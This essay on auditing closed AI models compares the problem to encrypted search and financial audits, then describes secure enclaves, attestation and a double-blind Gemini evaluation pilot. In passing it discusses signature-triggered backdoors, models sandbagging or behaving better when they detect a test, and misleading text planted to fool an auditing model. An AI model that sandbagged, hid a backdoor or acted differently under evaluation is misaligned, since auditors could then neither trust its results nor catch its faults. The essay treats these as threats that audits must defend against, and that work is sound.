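Auditors miss the least without the internals when they are asking how often a model does something. Fairness gaps, error rates and refusal rates are facts about outputs, so an auditor can measure them as precisely as the number of queries allows. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than one such request in a thousand. For these questions, auditors should ask for more queries and a realistic sample of what users send before they ask for activations.

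Lies and hidden objectives fall in between. The outputs contain clues, and an auditor with enough of them can often work out the lie or objective. The attacks on searchable encryption, in which the server pieced together Bob's searches from the results it could see, are a closer comparison than searching ciphertext. In both cases, it helps to have more observations and a good idea of what to expect.

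The internals are also less useful to an auditor than the key is to Bob. Bob's key turns the ciphertext back into exactly what Alice wrote, while an auditor with the weights still has to work out what they mean. For some questions, current methods do no better than guessing.

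## Do the roles and the reasons match?

So far, the comparison has mostly covered what a party without the key can find out. Whether anyone should give that party access depends on who it is and why it wants to look.

| | Encrypted messages | Closed AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Whose secret is it? | Alice's and Bob's | The developer's, though its logs also contain users' secrets |
| Who holds the key? | Alice and Bob | The developer |
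| Who is shut out? | The messaging company, and anyone who hacks it or sends it a court order | Auditors, rivals, the public and most regulators |
| Who wants a search? | Bob, for his own mail; the company and the police, for crimes | Auditors and regulators |
| Who suffers if the secrecy fails? | Alice and Bob, and possibly other users | The developer, and the public if a thief misuses the model |
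| Who suffers if the search fails? | Bob, slightly; victims of undetected crimes, severely | Users and the public, if a dangerous fault goes unnoticed |

A messaging company can't read its users' encrypted messages, but an AI developer can access its own model. An auditor therefore needs the cooperation of a developer that may not like the result. Police who want to read Alice's messages are in the same position, so an audit is more like a police search than like Bob's search for "invoice".

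### Unable or unwilling

If a court orders WhatsApp to produce a message that reads "the invoice is late", the company can hand over only ciphertext. Knodel and colleagues count this among the benefits of end-to-end encryption, since the messages stay out of reach even when a government asks for them. An AI developer could obey a similar order for its model's weights almost immediately, because its servers use them to answer every customer's question.

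One reply is that the messaging company chose to make itself unable to read messages. It writes the app, so it could release an update that sends it a readable copy of every message. Meta made Instagram's messages readable again in May 2026 by dropping the encryption option. Knodel and colleagues recall that Apple and Facebook won praise in 2016 for refusing to build weaknesses into their encryption, which implies that they could have built them.

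This is a good reply for future messages but not for old ones. Once the phones have deleted their keys, no update can decrypt the copies on a server. A way around the encryption would also put other users at risk, which is central to the case against police keys.

Laws on decryption orders often reflect this difference. A 1994 American law requires telephone companies to build in wiretapping, but not to decrypt a customer's calls unless they supplied the encryption and can undo it. Australia's 2018 law lets the authorities order companies to help, but not to build in a "systemic weakness". British ministers can go further and order a company to remove encryption it applied itself, where practicable. In early 2025 the British government reportedly used this power to demand access to Apple's encrypted backups. Apple stopped offering these backups in Britain.

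Governments can also order the key-holder to give access. British police can require a suspect to hand over a key or the readable text, and a suspect who refuses can be imprisoned for two years, or five in cases involving national security or child abuse. American courts disagree about whether the constitutional right against self-incrimination lets a suspect withhold a phone's passcode. An order to open a model is closest to an order to Bob, but an American developer has weaker grounds for refusing than Bob would, because companies have no right against self-incrimination.

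### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power of this kind. The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official online text of that part of the Act, sets out when the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may evaluate a general-purpose model. In outline, it works like this:

1. The AI Office asks the developer for information under a separate article, 91.
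2. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, the AI Office may evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states. It may also do so to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.
3. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.
4. The Commission then requests access, giving its legal basis, reasons and a deadline, and stating the fines for refusing.

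The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission may ask for, including weights, source code, the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Access may extend to everything the developer's employees have, as long as it suits the purpose of the evaluation. Any outside experts the Commission appoints must keep what they learn confidential and follow security protocols, and the Commission must consider their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

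The Commission can also require the developer to stop logging the evaluation where necessary. This keeps the test questions from the developer but removes a record that could show whether an inspector had copied something, so someone else should keep that log.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence that the developer broke the rules. But the evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

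The AI Office has started with the information requests, sending the first formal ones on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission disclosed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring, after their models hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a report that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Unsatisfactory answers to the formal requests could allow the AI Office to examine the models themselves, because insufficient information is one of the grounds for an evaluation, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

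Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the incidents also raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. If that exemption applies here, the Commission may have the least power over unreleased models, which are also the ones outsiders know least about.

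The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and developers who don't sign it have to show compliance by other means. Signatories with the most capable models agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models. They normally choose the evaluators themselves, and they don't need any if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they can't find anyone suitable. The code therefore doesn't give any particular auditor a right to see the weights.

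### What California and New York can demand

American state laws require much less. New York's original frontier AI law, signed in December 2025, required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, explains that the state dropped this requirement in March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's equivalent, in force since the start of 2026, never required an audit.

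Both laws require large developers to publish their safety framework, disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A developer that used no outside evaluators can simply disclose that. The California Governor's Office (2025) also highlights a channel for reporting safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers, who can reveal a problem even if no auditor has access. California's penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, while in the EU a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million.

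California added two laws on auditors in September 2026. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law will have to register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the law, shows that auditors must then report any material gaps in their access. The law does not entitle them to the access they lacked.

The other law creates state-approved "independent verification organizations", but a press release from the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the framework as voluntary. The state has until January 2028 to take the steps needed to select and regulate them, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

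Congress may override some of this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft bill by a House Republican and a House Democrat.

In California and New York, an auditor still depends on the developer's permission. Legislators could change that, but they can't make a messaging company decrypt a message it has no key for.

### A model still answers questions

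Cryptographers design ciphertext to reveal nothing about a message's contents, so a server's operator can collect a million encrypted messages without learning what is in them. But an auditor who asks a closed model a million questions learns a great deal about it, because models are built to give informative answers and most of their faults show up in some of those answers.

The best reply is that an auditor can ask only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. They point out that the same model can act quite differently in another application, and that the developer controls many of the settings that affect its behavior. A test through the developer's standard interface might therefore miss a fault that appears only when a hospital connects the model to its records.

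In one case the auditor's problem is as hard as the server's. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could hide a trigger in a model using a digital signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Applied to a model that approves loans, it would work roughly like this:

1. The developer adds a small program that treats part of every application, such as the last digits of the requested amount and some spare fields, as a possible signature on the rest.
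2. If the signature is valid, the program approves the loan. Otherwise the original model decides as usual.
3. The developer gives valid signatures to its friends.

An auditor without the secret key cannot realistically find an application on which the altered model differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. An auditor with the weights could see the added program. However, Goldwasser and colleagues also built a trigger for one simple type of model that stays hidden even from someone who has the weights.

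This proof covers deliberate sabotage and doesn't show that ordinary faults are as well hidden. A model that discriminates because of its training data does so without checking for a signature, so enough questions will usually reveal the pattern. So for most audits, being able to run the model is a real difference from encrypted search, but it matters much less when the auditor suspects the developer of hiding something on purpose.

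### Opened weights are hard to read

When Bob's phone decrypts a message, he can read it. An auditor who opens a model gets billions of numbers. In the toy model from the earlier example of stealing a last layer, two internal numbers, a and b, determined the scores of four words:

| Word | Score | Weights the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| late | a | 1, 0 |
| today | b | 0, 1 |
| lunch | a + b | 1, 1 |
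| train | 2a − b | 2, −1 |

The weights show exactly how to calculate each score, but not what a and b mean. To find out, the auditor has to run sentences through the model and see when each number rises. Perhaps a is high for sentences about railways, or perhaps for anything about delays. Real models have thousands of such numbers at each of dozens of layers, and each number usually helps to represent many things.

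Researchers can test a guess about what activations mean by changing them. Tlaie and Farrell describe a technique called concept erasure. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model uses applicants' sex to decide on loans. The auditor finds the pattern in the activations that predicts sex, removes it and runs the same applications again. If the decisions change, the model was probably using that information. If they don't, either the model wasn't using it or the auditor failed to remove all of it.

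Progress on reading whole models has been slow. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced the steps one of the company's smaller models took to produce particular answers. They got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt took a person several hours to work through. Some researchers now train language models to describe another model's activations in words. This saves time, but the auditor has to check whether the description is right.

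In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell wrote that sparse autoencoders were probably one of the most promising techniques for reading activations, but the autoencoders were only occasionally useful in the AuditBench experiments described earlier. As of 2026, researchers can often check a specific suspicion about a model, but they cannot identify everything it might do.

The developer has much the same difficulty. Alice knows what she wrote to Bob, but Tlaie and Farrell note that even developers have limited insight into how their models work. A developer can hold the key and still not know whether its model has a hidden fault, so an auditor can't find out by questioning the staff.

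However, an auditor can often use weights without understanding them. In the sandbagging tests, for example, fine-tuning brought out hidden abilities that nobody could read in the weights. Decrypted messages aren't always clear either. "The usual place at nine" means little to a police officer who doesn't know the place. Because weights are hard to read, there is reason to expect less from white-box access, but that doesn't make the access useless.

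### Searching for something nobody has named

Bob knows he is looking for "invoice", but an auditor may be looking for any serious fault, without knowing what it is or whether there is one. The searchable encryption described earlier requires Bob's phone to produce a token for a particular word, so an auditor could not use it to search for "anything dangerous".

The difference is only partial. Many audit questions are about known items, such as whether a certain book was in the training data or whether the model refuses a fixed list of requests. California's new registration law covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and an auditor can mostly turn those controls into a checklist. In messaging, a company trying to find new abuse images or adults grooming children is also looking for things that aren't on any list.

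Limiting what a search leaks requires someone to decide in advance what the answer may contain. That is easy for a yes-or-no question about one book but harder for an open-ended search. When an auditor is following up a strange result, the next question depends on the last answer, and nobody knows at the start which files will matter. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change an audit's scope as issues emerge. A company that fixes the list of permitted questions at the start protects its secrets better but probably gets a worse audit.

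An open-ended search can also fail without anyone noticing. If Bob's search for "invoice" finds nothing, he knows something is wrong, because he remembers the message. An auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the model has no problems or the search missed them.

Two teams working separately can give a rough estimate of how many faults remain unfound. Suppose one finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's 12. If it was equally likely to find any fault, its 10 are about half of the total, so there are about 20 (12 × 10 / 6). The teams found 16 between them, which leaves about 4. Software engineers have used this method to estimate how many bugs remain. The estimate is too low if some faults are hard for everyone to find, and an auditor should worry about those most.

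### Whose interest does the secrecy serve?

Encryption protects billions of people from companies, criminals and governments more powerful than they are. Knodel and colleagues mention journalists, dissidents and activists in particular, and explain that these people also benefit when everyone else uses the same app. If only dissidents used encryption, just having the app would attract suspicion. Weakening encryption for ordinary users therefore also harms people at risk.

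Model secrecy mainly protects a few companies. New York and California apply their strictest rules to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. One developer's secrecy does not protect another's the way one user's encryption helps protect a dissident. An auditor could examine a single company's model without exposing anyone else's.

Secrecy around a closed model can protect the public too, because stolen weights can cause harm and a developer's logs contain ordinary users' conversations. Encryption also protects people who exchange abuse images, so it can harm the public as well as help it.

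But the risk of theft is only a weak reason to refuse auditors documents or supervised tests. The public also has an interest in someone finding a dangerous fault. The developer cannot neutrally weigh the risk of theft against the risk of missing such a fault, because it would lose money from theft and might lose money from an embarrassing audit. Bob makes a similar decision about his messages, but he bears most of the consequences himself.

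A company's reasons deserve more weight than its motives. Knodel and colleagues observe that encryption suited the business plans of the companies that introduced it, and worry that demand for AI training data is changing those plans. Protecting users was worthwhile even though messaging companies had commercial motives for doing it. Likewise, a developer's security argument can be sound even if secrecy is also profitable.

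### The financial auditor

Auditing a closed model can also be compared to auditing a company's accounts. An accounting firm sees its client's contracts, debts and bank balances. It tests a sample of the transactions and checks the balances directly with the bank. Then it publishes an opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture. Investors can read this opinion, but the audit gives rivals no information about the client's contracts beyond what the accounts already show.

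The comparison with accounting, unlike the one with encryption, explains how a secret can be open to one outsider and closed to everyone else. End-to-end encryption has failed if a third person can read the message, but an accounting auditor is supposed to read the books and has a professional duty not to reveal them. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details of AI systems should remain confidential, so they want auditors who can see those details and publish conclusions.

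Companies also face consequences for refusing to cooperate with a financial audit. If a company withholds important records, its auditor has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one, and lenders and investors notice. California's rule on reporting gaps in access could have a similar effect, but only if customers and insurers come to expect an audit.

Accountants have long dealt with the recursive oversight problem, in which someone has to watch the inspector. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts. In 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress responded to the collapse by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines audit firms. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want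 waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contracts so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

Some of this is already in California's registration law. Auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Licensed accountants can meet several of the requirements by following their profession's existing standards. An earlier version also barred auditors from disclosing a client's confidential information, with exceptions for court orders and official inquiries, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The final law does not include this ban. Accountants still have a professional duty of secrecy, but other auditors' duties will probably depend on their contracts.

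The comparison with financial auditing has weaknesses. An accountant can check a company's cash with its bank, but usually no outside party can confirm what a developer's training data contained. Accountants also have detailed rules about what counts as revenue, while standards for AI audits are at an early stage. And unlike a ledger, which contains the same figures whoever reads it, a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

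Company accounts cover a fixed period that has already ended, but a developer can change an AI model or the software around it after an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make findings misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that findings should expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and that automated checks should continue between full audits.

In both fields, the company being audited usually pays the auditor, who may therefore hesitate to upset a good customer. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other payment arrangements. For example, a regulator could choose the auditor and collect the fee from the developer, but it would need enough expertise to choose well.

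Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits and put the best current practice at the lowest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the developer. Financial auditors don't promise that either. They offer "reasonable" assurance, and careful fraud sometimes gets past them.

Finally, a financial auditor has to see the books. A leaked ledger may embarrass a company or help a rival, but much of it is out of date within a year or two, and nobody can use it to build a weapon. Accountants have therefore had little need for ways to check books they aren't allowed to read. A developer that considers its weights too dangerous to show anyone needs a method that accounting doesn't provide.

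## Can an auditor test weights it is not allowed to see?

An auditor can test weights it is not allowed to see by using a secure enclave. The developer sends its weights into the enclave, the auditor sends in its test questions, and only an agreed result comes out. In the summer of 2026, Google let two outside evaluators test one of its closed models this way. Trask and colleagues call the method a double-blind evaluation, because the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. Google's evaluators got the model's answers but no activations, so they effectively had black-box access with secret questions. Other researchers have designed enclaves that would let an auditor examine activations too, and have tested parts of the design on an openly available model.

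### Why auditors have secrets

Bucknall and colleagues argue that most work on access to closed models protects the developer's privacy and neglects the auditor's. Test questions can end up in a model's training data, and Trask and colleagues cite evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tried OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions, because they could reach the model only through OpenAI's interface and did not want to expose their fully private set.

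Some questions are also dangerous in themselves. A government that tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks may have to write down information it would rather keep classified. Auditors may want to keep their scoring rule secret too, since a developer that knows the rule can build a model to satisfy it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility that a developer cheats by training its model to underperform on the auditor's questions, or to behave safely only on those questions.

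Developers can promise not to log the questions, and many contracts include that promise, but the auditor cannot check whether they keep it. The auditor could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has ever received a leading closed model's weights for this purpose.

An enclave hides the test questions from the developer's staff but not from the model, so a model that detects the style of a safety test can still behave better during the test than it would in ordinary use.

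### How attestation works

The auditor has to know that it is sending its questions to a real enclave running the right software, and not to an ordinary computer that pretends to be one. Trask and colleagues describe how the hardware makes this possible:

1. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
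2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. Anyone who removes the memory and reads it finds ciphertext.
3. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next layer before starting it. These hashes are called measurements.
4. The auditor sends the enclave a new random number, called a nonce. The enclave replies with a report that contains the measurements and the nonce, signed with the chip's private key. This signed report is the attestation.
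5. The auditor's computer checks the signature and compares the measurements with the ones it expects. Only if they all match does it send the questions. It encrypts them with a public key from the report, and only this enclave has the key to decrypt them.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the attestation as

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

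The nonce stops a dishonest host from replaying an old attestation that it saved before changing the software.

Suppose the enclave loads firmware, then an operating system, then a test program. One common way to link the measurements is to compute m₁ = H(firmware), m₂ = H(m₁, operating system) and m₃ = H(m₂, test program). If an administrator adds one line to the operating system to copy the questions to a disk outside the enclave, both m₂ and m₃ change, and the auditor's computer sends nothing.

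A measurement is only a number, so the auditor also has to know which software produces it. Ideally, the source code is public and anyone who compiles it gets a bit-for-bit identical file. The auditor can then compile the code and compute the expected measurement, or rely on others who have done so. One honest person who gets a different number is enough to expose a substitution. But the chip's lowest layers of software are closed, so the auditor has to trust Intel or AMD for those.

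Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. If the operating system allows remote logins, an administrator could log in after the check and make changes. Enclaves therefore run stripped-down software that has no remote login, keyboard or screen and tightly limits outgoing messages.

### Protecting two parties from each other

Cloud companies sell enclaves to protect one customer from the cloud company. An audit involves two parties who also need protection from each other. Yao's two millionaires could easily get this protection from an enclave. One of them starts it with a short public program that compares their bank balances, prints who is richer and deletes everything. Both read the program, check the attestation and send in their balances.

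This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. But a developer's inference code, the software that runs the model, contains trade secrets, and an auditor's scoring code may reveal the auditor's methods. If each side hides its code, neither can tell whether the other's code will copy its data out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking the code into small pieces. How a developer arranges the operations in a model may be secret, but the operations, such as multiplying two matrices, are in textbooks. The developer can black out parts of its code as long as those parts call only functions on an agreed list. The list includes adding and multiplying but nothing that opens a network connection or writes data where it could leave the enclave. A program called syft-restrict checks this automatically, so the auditor can approve code it can't fully read. The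 same rule lets the auditor hide its scoring code from the developer.

The agreed result can still leak information about the weights. Hidden scoring code could, in principle, report a score of 0.7318 in which the last three digits are part of a weight. Both parties therefore have to keep the result short, or at least agree on what it may contain.

### The Gemini pilot

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had released a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. AVERI, a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, ran the first evaluation. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks, and no model had processed them before. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation with its own questions,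 written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

| Item | Who supplied it | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and inference code | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Questions in the first evaluation | MLCommons | MLCommons and AVERI |
| Questions in the second evaluation | Singapore's institute | Singapore's institute |
| The model's answers | The model, inside the enclave | The evaluator that asked the questions |
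| Report on the first evaluation | AVERI | AVERI and Google |

OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software through which the parties submit and approve code. In the standard procedure, one party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power. The developer can first provide a fake model with the same interface, so the auditor can write and debug its test without using the real one. Both parties then check the attestation and upload their code and data. The enclave runs no code until both have approved it. They decide in advance who receives the result.

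In the pilot, the enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with a single NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and graded them itself. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method works but learned nothing about Gemini. Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

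*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a similar, earlier evaluation that OpenMined ran in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and public biology questions, so it put no real secrets at risk. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the trial gave useful feedback on the features still missing, but did not reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' actual secrets.

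Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%. They took this figure from measurements NVIDIA published in 2023 and did not measure it in the pilot. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran language models on NVIDIA's newer B200 chips with the protection switched on and off, and also found a slowdown of only a few percent when they configured the software correctly.

The larger burden was the time lawyers spent writing agreements and engineers spent reviewing code, which Trask and colleagues call the main bottleneck. This bottleneck will matter more as audits become compulsory. MINT Research reports that from 2028 Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits. Carly Tryens of AVERI complains that such rules require security and privacy with little guidance on how to provide them.

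### What AVERI had to take on trust

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state flatly in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical paper, which Messing and Isaac also co-wrote, gives a more qualified account.

Google's engineers could not rebuild Gemini entirely from open-source parts in the time they had, so some of the code inside the enclave was proprietary. AVERI knew and accepted that it could not inspect all of this code and that the agreed list of functions did not cover all of it. Google's model server communicated with the other software through a local channel that does not use a network. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the hidden code had no other way to send data out of the enclave.

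Nobody outside Google could fully check the operating system either. Google publishes its source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build includes private signing keys, so an outsider who compiles the same source gets a different file. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave. Here the cloud company was Google, so AVERI was relying on Intel and NVIDIA to keep the questions hidden from the company that owned the building, the machine, the operating system and the model. WhatsApp's users are in a similar position, since Meta runs the enclaves that are supposed to keep their messages from Meta.

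It seems very unlikely that Google attacked its own enclave to read a few test questions about a cheap, year-old model. The arrangement was also clearly better than a promise not to log anything, because cheating would have required deliberate work by skilled engineers and would have been embarrassing if discovered. But it offers less protection when the developer has a lot to gain from seeing the questions. That is more likely in cybersecurity and government evaluations, where Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind tests to be most valuable.

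AVERI could learn from the pilot how often Gemini gave harmful answers to a fair sample of questions it had not trained on. The pilot could not have exposed a model like Cedar, which imitated a weaker one, because AVERI saw only the answers. An enclave can help against a developer that secretly answers a different question, if the auditor can inspect the enclave's code to make sure that the model receives the right question and that nobody replaces the answer.

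### Reading activations inside the enclave

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports broad academic agreement that secure infrastructure can support deeper access, but also that developers have put less in place than is possible. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes how to close that gap. Its design runs the model in an enclave, with a standard interface that lets the auditor request internal signals but not the weights. Everything the auditor wants to take out passes through a checkpoint that limits how much of the model anyone could reconstruct. According to the paper, enclaves are ready for production use, but someone still has to build and test the interface for internal signals. The paper offers three layouts that divide trust differently, in the hope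 that more developers will agree to take part.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has a very similar design and has begun to test it. Alejandro Tlaie led this work, following the case that Tlaie and Farrell made in 2025 for secure tests of model internals. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list four things an auditor could do:

| Method | What the auditor learns | Possible use |
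|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | The internal numbers for a given input | Train a probe to detect lies |
| Steering | How answers change when the auditor alters activations | Test whether a loan model relies on applicants' sex |
| Expert-routing analysis | Which specialised parts of the model handle each word | See whether dangerous requests take an unusual path |
| Input gradients | How much each part of the input affects a chosen result | Find wording that breaks a refusal |

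Fine-tuning is not on the list, although it worked best in the sandbagging tests. An enclave could in principle also fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on one correct answer, return the new test scores and delete the copy.

Some of these signals can reveal weights. In the toy model from earlier, the score for "train" was 2a − b. Its gradient with respect to a and b is (2, −1), and those are the weights the developer wanted to hide. Gradients at the model's input mix the effects of many layers, so weights are much harder to recover from them, but a large collection could still help someone copy the model.

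The checkpoint is therefore as important as the enclave. Suppose an auditor records 4,096 numbers from one layer for every token in 1,000 transcripts of 500 tokens each. At two bytes per number, the recordings take up about 4 gigabytes. If the auditor trains its lie detector inside the enclave and takes away only one four-byte score per transcript, it leaves with 4 kilobytes, a million times less. Releasing raw activations from just before and just after a matrix multiplication would be far riskier, because 4,096 suitable recordings are enough to solve for the matrix, and nine transcripts contain 4,500.

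Receiving only scores works for an auditor who knows what to test. In an open-ended search, the auditor may need to run a dozen small programs in an afternoon. In a system like PySyft, the developer has to approve each program, which gives the developer a chance to refuse, delay or work out what the auditor suspects. The two parties could instead agree beforehand on a set of functions that the auditor may combine freely, with a daily limit on how much data leaves the system.

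### What it costs to look inside

Pour Demain tested GLM-5.1, an openly available Chinese model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 chips and recorded the model's activations with vllm-lens, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil hosted the test, report that the enclave's encryption made the model 33% to 38% slower.

This is much more than the usual 5% to 7%, mainly because the recording tool has to turn off a shortcut. To produce one token, the computer's main processor sends hundreds of instructions to the AI chip. Normally the software saves this sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. But replaying skips the code that copies out activations, so with the tool running, every instruction has to be sent separately. Enclaves encrypt the traffic between the two chips, so the extra instructions mean more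 traffic to encrypt.

McCann-Sayles and Verma separate the causes in a set of timings:

| Setup | Encryption off | Encryption on | Slowdown from encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Shortcut off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Shortcut off, recording activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

The figures they give specifically for GLM-5.1 are a little lower, at 6.7% with the shortcut and 33.4% when recording activations.

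The percentages understate how much the test slows the model. Recording activations in an enclave takes 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long as ordinary use (0.445 seconds). Most of the slowdown comes from losing the shortcut, which an auditor who recorded activations on an unprotected machine would lose too. A set of tests that normally takes one day would take about five, which seems acceptable for an audit but not for permanent monitoring. The tool could keep the shortcut for every layer it isn't recording, though nobody had built this version when McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote.

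Model size is a harder limit. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.1 takes up 744 gigabytes, which fits in the roughly 1,100 gigabytes of memory on eight H200s. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says enclaves are typically not yet practical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Those models need many machines with encrypted connections between them, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step.

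### A result that others can check

A reader of AVERI's report would have to take AVERI's word for what happened. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks in an enclave so that the hardware vouches for the result. The enclave could sign a certificate stating that the model with fingerprint 7c1 scored 94% on the benchmark with fingerprint b20. A regulator could check the signature without seeing the model or the questions. (A zero-knowledge proof can do something similar without special hardware, but with far more computation.)

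The certificate also identifies the enclave's software. If researchers later find a flaw in one version, the regulator can reject every certificate that depended on that version.

It doesn't show that customers use model 7c1. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer may be tempted to submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more useful one. Ruling this out would require the servers that answer customers to attest to the same fingerprint. This idea got a lot of attention at the AViD workshop, partly because developers have their own uses for it, such as detecting an employee who has tampered with a model.

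### Using a model as the auditor

Besides the model under test, the enclave could run a second model as the auditor. This model would read the developer's secrets and output only its conclusions. The LessWrong post described earlier proposed this for yes-or-no questions about a company's conduct.

Duddu and He have built a general version, though they tested it on private documents rather than audits. In one example, a patient's notes stay in the enclave while somebody asks whether the symptoms fit stable angina, and a language model reads the notes and answers. Ordinary cryptography can't easily handle this question because the answer depends on what the notes mean, and running a language model on encrypted data takes hundreds of seconds per token.

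An enclave alone would not keep the notes secret, because a user could ask the model to repeat them. Duddu and He train the model to resist such requests, and add a monitor that rewrites any answer that still reveals sensitive information. This training reduced the model's performance on other tasks by less than six percentage points. When the model searches a collection of documents, it reads every one in turn and keeps notes on what it finds. The host therefore can't tell which documents were relevant, whereas the server that handled Bob's encrypted searches could.

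This could ease the conflict between allowing open-ended searches and limiting leakage. A model in an enclave could go through a developer's training logs, follow up on anything that looked strange and change its plans many times without revealing anything outside the enclave. The enclave would then delete everything the model had read, which a human auditor can't do with their own memory.

The developer would still have several ways to influence the answer. In Duddu and He's design, the owner of the data defines what counts as sensitive, so a developer could declare embarrassing facts sensitive and have the monitor remove them. It could also leave out files, because attestation covers the software in the enclave, not whether the data people put in is complete and accurate. It could plant text in the logs to mislead the auditing model and, if that model is openly available, test the text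 on it beforehand. Even without interference, the model might misread the evidence, as the agent in AuditBench often did.

### When enclaves fail

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), considers enclaves a significant extra layer of defence, but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. An auditor has to worry about such an administrator at the developer's data centre.

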